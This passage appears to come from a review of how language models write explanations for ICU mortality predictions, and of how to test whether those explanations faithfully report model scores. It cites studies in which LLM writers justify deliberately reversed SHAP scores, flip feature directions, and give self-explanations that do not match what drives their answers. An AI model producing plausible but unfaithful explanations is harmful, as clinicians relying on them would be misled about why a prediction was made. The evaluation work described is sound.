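In one set-up, the writer receives the mortality model's scores along with the patient's data. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) uses this set-up to explain predictions of death in heart-failure patients from MIMIC-IV, giving the writer SHAP scores, clinical notes and reference material on medical terms and thresholds. The explanations scored 0.807 on measures meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for SHAP output alone. However, a sentence about failing kidneys could come from the scores or the notes, and the reader may not be able to tell which.

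In the other set-up, the writer receives only the patient's data and the predicted risk, so the text can't depend on how the model arrived at that risk. Suppose the two models from the previous section, one using the woman's kidney results and the other the frequency of her blood tests, predict the same risk. The writer gets identical input, so apart from random differences in wording it produces the same paragraph, probably about her kidneys. That paragraph is right about the kidney model only because that model happens to match medical knowledge.

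### The eICU feasibility study

*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the set-up without scores. It used the small public demonstration version of eICU, with 2,353 stays and a death rate of 8.1%. The mortality model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and it had an AUROC of 0.855. A small language model with three billion parameters explained 38 of its predictions in two ways, with a single prompt and with a pipeline of four fixed steps: interpret the data, apply clinical guidelines, weigh possible diagnoses, and write the explanation.

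The researchers first searched the texts for words such as "survived" or "expired", which could mean that the writer had revealed the patient's actual outcome. They removed one single-prompt explanation and none from the pipeline, too small a difference to favour either. Fourteen of the remaining patients had SHAP scores. For each, the researchers divided the number of features in both the text and SHAP's top three by the number in either. Two lists of three features with one in common would score 1/5, or 0.2.

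| Measure | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with SHAP's top three | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Text matches the predicted risk level | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Use of clinical guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Use of the patient's own values | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |

The pipeline made the explanations more medical but did not bring them closer to the model. Even with the single prompt, half of the explanations included none of SHAP's top three features. Picking three variables at random from the 17 in the study's patient summary would give an average overlap of about 0.11, which is within the 95% confidence intervals for both methods. This comparison is rough, because the chance level would be lower if the model had more inputs.

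Missing data may explain some of the mismatch. Lactate was one of the model's five most influential features overall, but it was missing for 81.5% of test patients. XGBoost can use a missing value in its prediction, but the writer of an explanation has little reason to mention a test that nobody ordered.

The study can't establish which method is better because it used only 14 patients and one small writer. The gap in matching the predicted risk level, for instance, is only two patients. The researchers used rules of thumb to match phrases in the text to model features, and no critical-care experts rated the explanations. The study also doesn't test whether a writer can report scores correctly, because its writer never received the SHAP scores.

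### Why wrong scores can still produce a convincing paragraph

A writer can find a medical reason for almost any score. High creatinine suggests failing kidneys, while low creatinine can suggest muscle loss and frailty, so the writer can explain why either one raises the risk. Very sick patients also have many abnormal results that an explanation could cite. Even a label can make an explanation more persuasive, as TI-SAE's concept names did.

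Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two set-ups directly in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*. GPT-4o wrote reports on 120 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, and another language model rated the quality of the reports from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Patient data only | With predicted risk | With risk and SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
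| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Five-turn conversation | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Changing the prompt raised the rating by as much as 20 points, while adding the risk and the SHAP scores raised it by 1 to 5 points. The ratings also cover recommended tests and treatment, so they don't measure faithfulness. But they show that a report written without any information about the model can be rated nearly as highly as one written with it.

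A more direct test is to give the writer false scores. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, did this with predictions about football awards, credit risk and school results. They reversed both the order and the direction of the four highest SHAP scores, so that scoring goals might appear to hurt a team's chances of an award. Given the writers' normal error rates, about 4% of features should have kept their original direction in the text, but 15% to 31% did, depending on the writer. In the school data, the writers most often restored the original direction for the number of classes a student had failed.

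So the writers sometimes ignored the scores in favour of common sense, and otherwise justified false scores. The researchers also measured how improbable the reasons in the texts were under another language model. Reversing the scores didn't consistently make the reasons more improbable, so an automatic check for strange-sounding claims would miss many of the explanations that justify false scores.

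Written explanations can also get the direction of real scores wrong. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five writers on rejected applicants and similar cases in credit, employment and education. The writers gave the correct direction for 71% to 99% of top features. In 86% of the errors, they presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the rejection. For example, GPT-4o-mini reversed the effect of one to five years' work experience in 37 of 39 cases.

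This kind of error would be especially harmful in medicine. In the pneumonia model described earlier, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. A writer that "corrected" this would hide what a doctor needs to know about the model.

### Recovering the scores from the text

If a text reports the scores accurately, a reader should be able to tell from it which features mattered most and in which direction. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated this check by giving a second language model the text and a list of possible features, but not the scores, and having it extract each feature's rank, direction and value. Comparing these with the originals revealed errors in all 60 texts based on shuffled scores, and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct texts by human authors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that uses the same comparison to send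 mistakes back to the writer for correction.

The recovery step needs its own check. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studied reports on a model that predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease within three years. In a sample of reports, a rule-based program found 120 statements about the direction or ranking of features, while a language model found 8,615 about direction alone. In a physician-confirmed annotation of 50 reports, 27 contained a wrong direction or a false fact about the patient, and the program had flagged none of those 27.

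Larger writer models did much better. When they filled in a fixed template, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters got 74%, 88% and 92% of directions right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made two direction errors in 4,228 statements across all prompts. A strong writer model can therefore repeat genuine scores with very few errors, but Kamalov didn't test reversed scores.

A written explanation can only be as faithful as the scores it is based on. In Kamalov's study, 12% to 23% of the total attribution typically went to tests that the patient hadn't had, because the model had to fill in the missing results. An explanation that repeated those scores perfectly would pass the recovery test and still cite a brain scan the patient never had.

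It is also unclear how much the text helps a reader. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models as stand-in readers of explanations for household electricity forecasts. The readers had to predict whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after a change to its three most influential inputs. They were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP scores alone and 57.9% when they also had the text, which is not a statistically clear improvement.

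In another task, the readers estimated the size of the forecast's error, and some received a text about the wrong week. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a text, 3.90 with the wrong text and 3.95 with the right one. Accuracy hardly differed. The effect of the wrong text on confidence narrowly missed statistical significance. Human readers might react differently.

### Changing what the text calls decisive

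Another test compares the written explanation with the model. A researcher changes the measurement given in the explanation as the reason for the predicted risk, then reruns the mortality model. If the risk barely changes, the explanation does not match what the model computed. The same cautions apply as in the earlier removal tests.

Kamalov ran a version of this test on 40 patients with complete records. Kamalov hid different combinations of their brain scans, spinal fluid results and genetic tests, and four writers produced 51,200 reports. Some reports claimed that obtaining a missing test result would, or would not, change the prediction. To check these claims, Kamalov restored the real result, reran the model and counted the prediction as changed if it moved by at least 10 percentage points.

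Before correction, the three smaller writers were right in 27% to 41% of these claims, depending on the prompt. Across all prompts, they claimed in 71% of cases that a test would matter, but it mattered in only 26%. Always answering "no" would have been right about 74% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right in 6% to 17% of its claims when writing free prose and in 82% when using a template.

The writers' input didn't show how the model would respond to the missing result, so they had to guess. When a program reran the model and returned wrong claims for revision, accuracy rose to 69% for the smaller writers and 99.9% for Claude. A hospital could avoid this guessing by producing such statements directly from the rerun.

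Some language models make the clinical prediction themselves and also explain it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions, then deleted each concept a model had cited and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts. It changed less often when the original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%).

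These figures are hard to interpret. A correct answer may rest on several findings, so removing any one of them might not change it. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because on average each model repeated the same answer in only 73% to 96% of runs even when the question was unaltered. Answers probably vary more on questions the models get wrong, which could explain part of the gap. Asking the unaltered question again the same number of times would show how much of the 23.3% is due to chance.

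*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how often a model's explanations mention a concept with how much that concept affects its answers. In one medical example, Claude's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs on arrival, which had an effect of only 0.07 on its answers. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the patient's mental state 10% of the time, although it was among the concepts with the largest effect on its answers.

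*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) found a starker mismatch in predictions of acute kidney injury for 300 MIMIC-IV patients. Without examples to learn from, a seven-billion-parameter language model missed every case, and its results imply that it predicted "no injury" for everyone. It still ranked five important features for each patient, although identical predictions leave no differences for features to explain. Adding XGBoost's SHAP scores to the prompt raised the overlap between the two models' top-five lists from 0.145 to 0.658. The language model had mostly copied XGBoost's explanations, and its accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%.

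A model can also generate a change to its input that would reverse its prediction. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that the strongest models tested could almost always do this, but usually changed far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models generally changed too little to reverse the prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often generated changes that worked, with a correlation of 0.87 between model size and success.

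### Testing a written version of the organ scores

These tests would also work on a paragraph about the ICU mortality model's organ contributions. For the man in shock, the contributions from highest to lowest are circulation, lungs, kidneys, nervous system, clotting and liver. A researcher could give a language model the man's record with the true contributions, then the same record with their order reversed, so that the liver comes first. Only the order can be reversed, because the contributions can't be negative. A second language model, which is given neither the record nor the contributions, would then try to recover the order from each paragraph.

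If the writer follows the scores, the recovered order matches the supplied order both times. If the writer instead ignores the scores and ranks the organs as the doctor did in the previous section, the rank correlation is 0.89 with the true scores and −0.89 with the reversed ones. Without the reversed version, 0.89 would look like strong evidence that the text reports the scores.

A writer might reject reversed scores because they look odd, but still follow ordinary ones. The researcher should therefore also try a subtler change, such as swapping the scores for the man's circulation and lungs. Both are failing badly, so either order is medically believable. A writer that reports the supplied order but warns that it conflicts with the man's results should pass, because that warning is useful to a doctor.

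The last step is to compare the text with the organ-by-organ replacement test proposed earlier for the relevance scores. If replacing the organ that the text ranks first doesn't produce the largest fall, the recovered order shows whether the writer changed the ranking or accurately repeated contributions that don't predict how the model responds.
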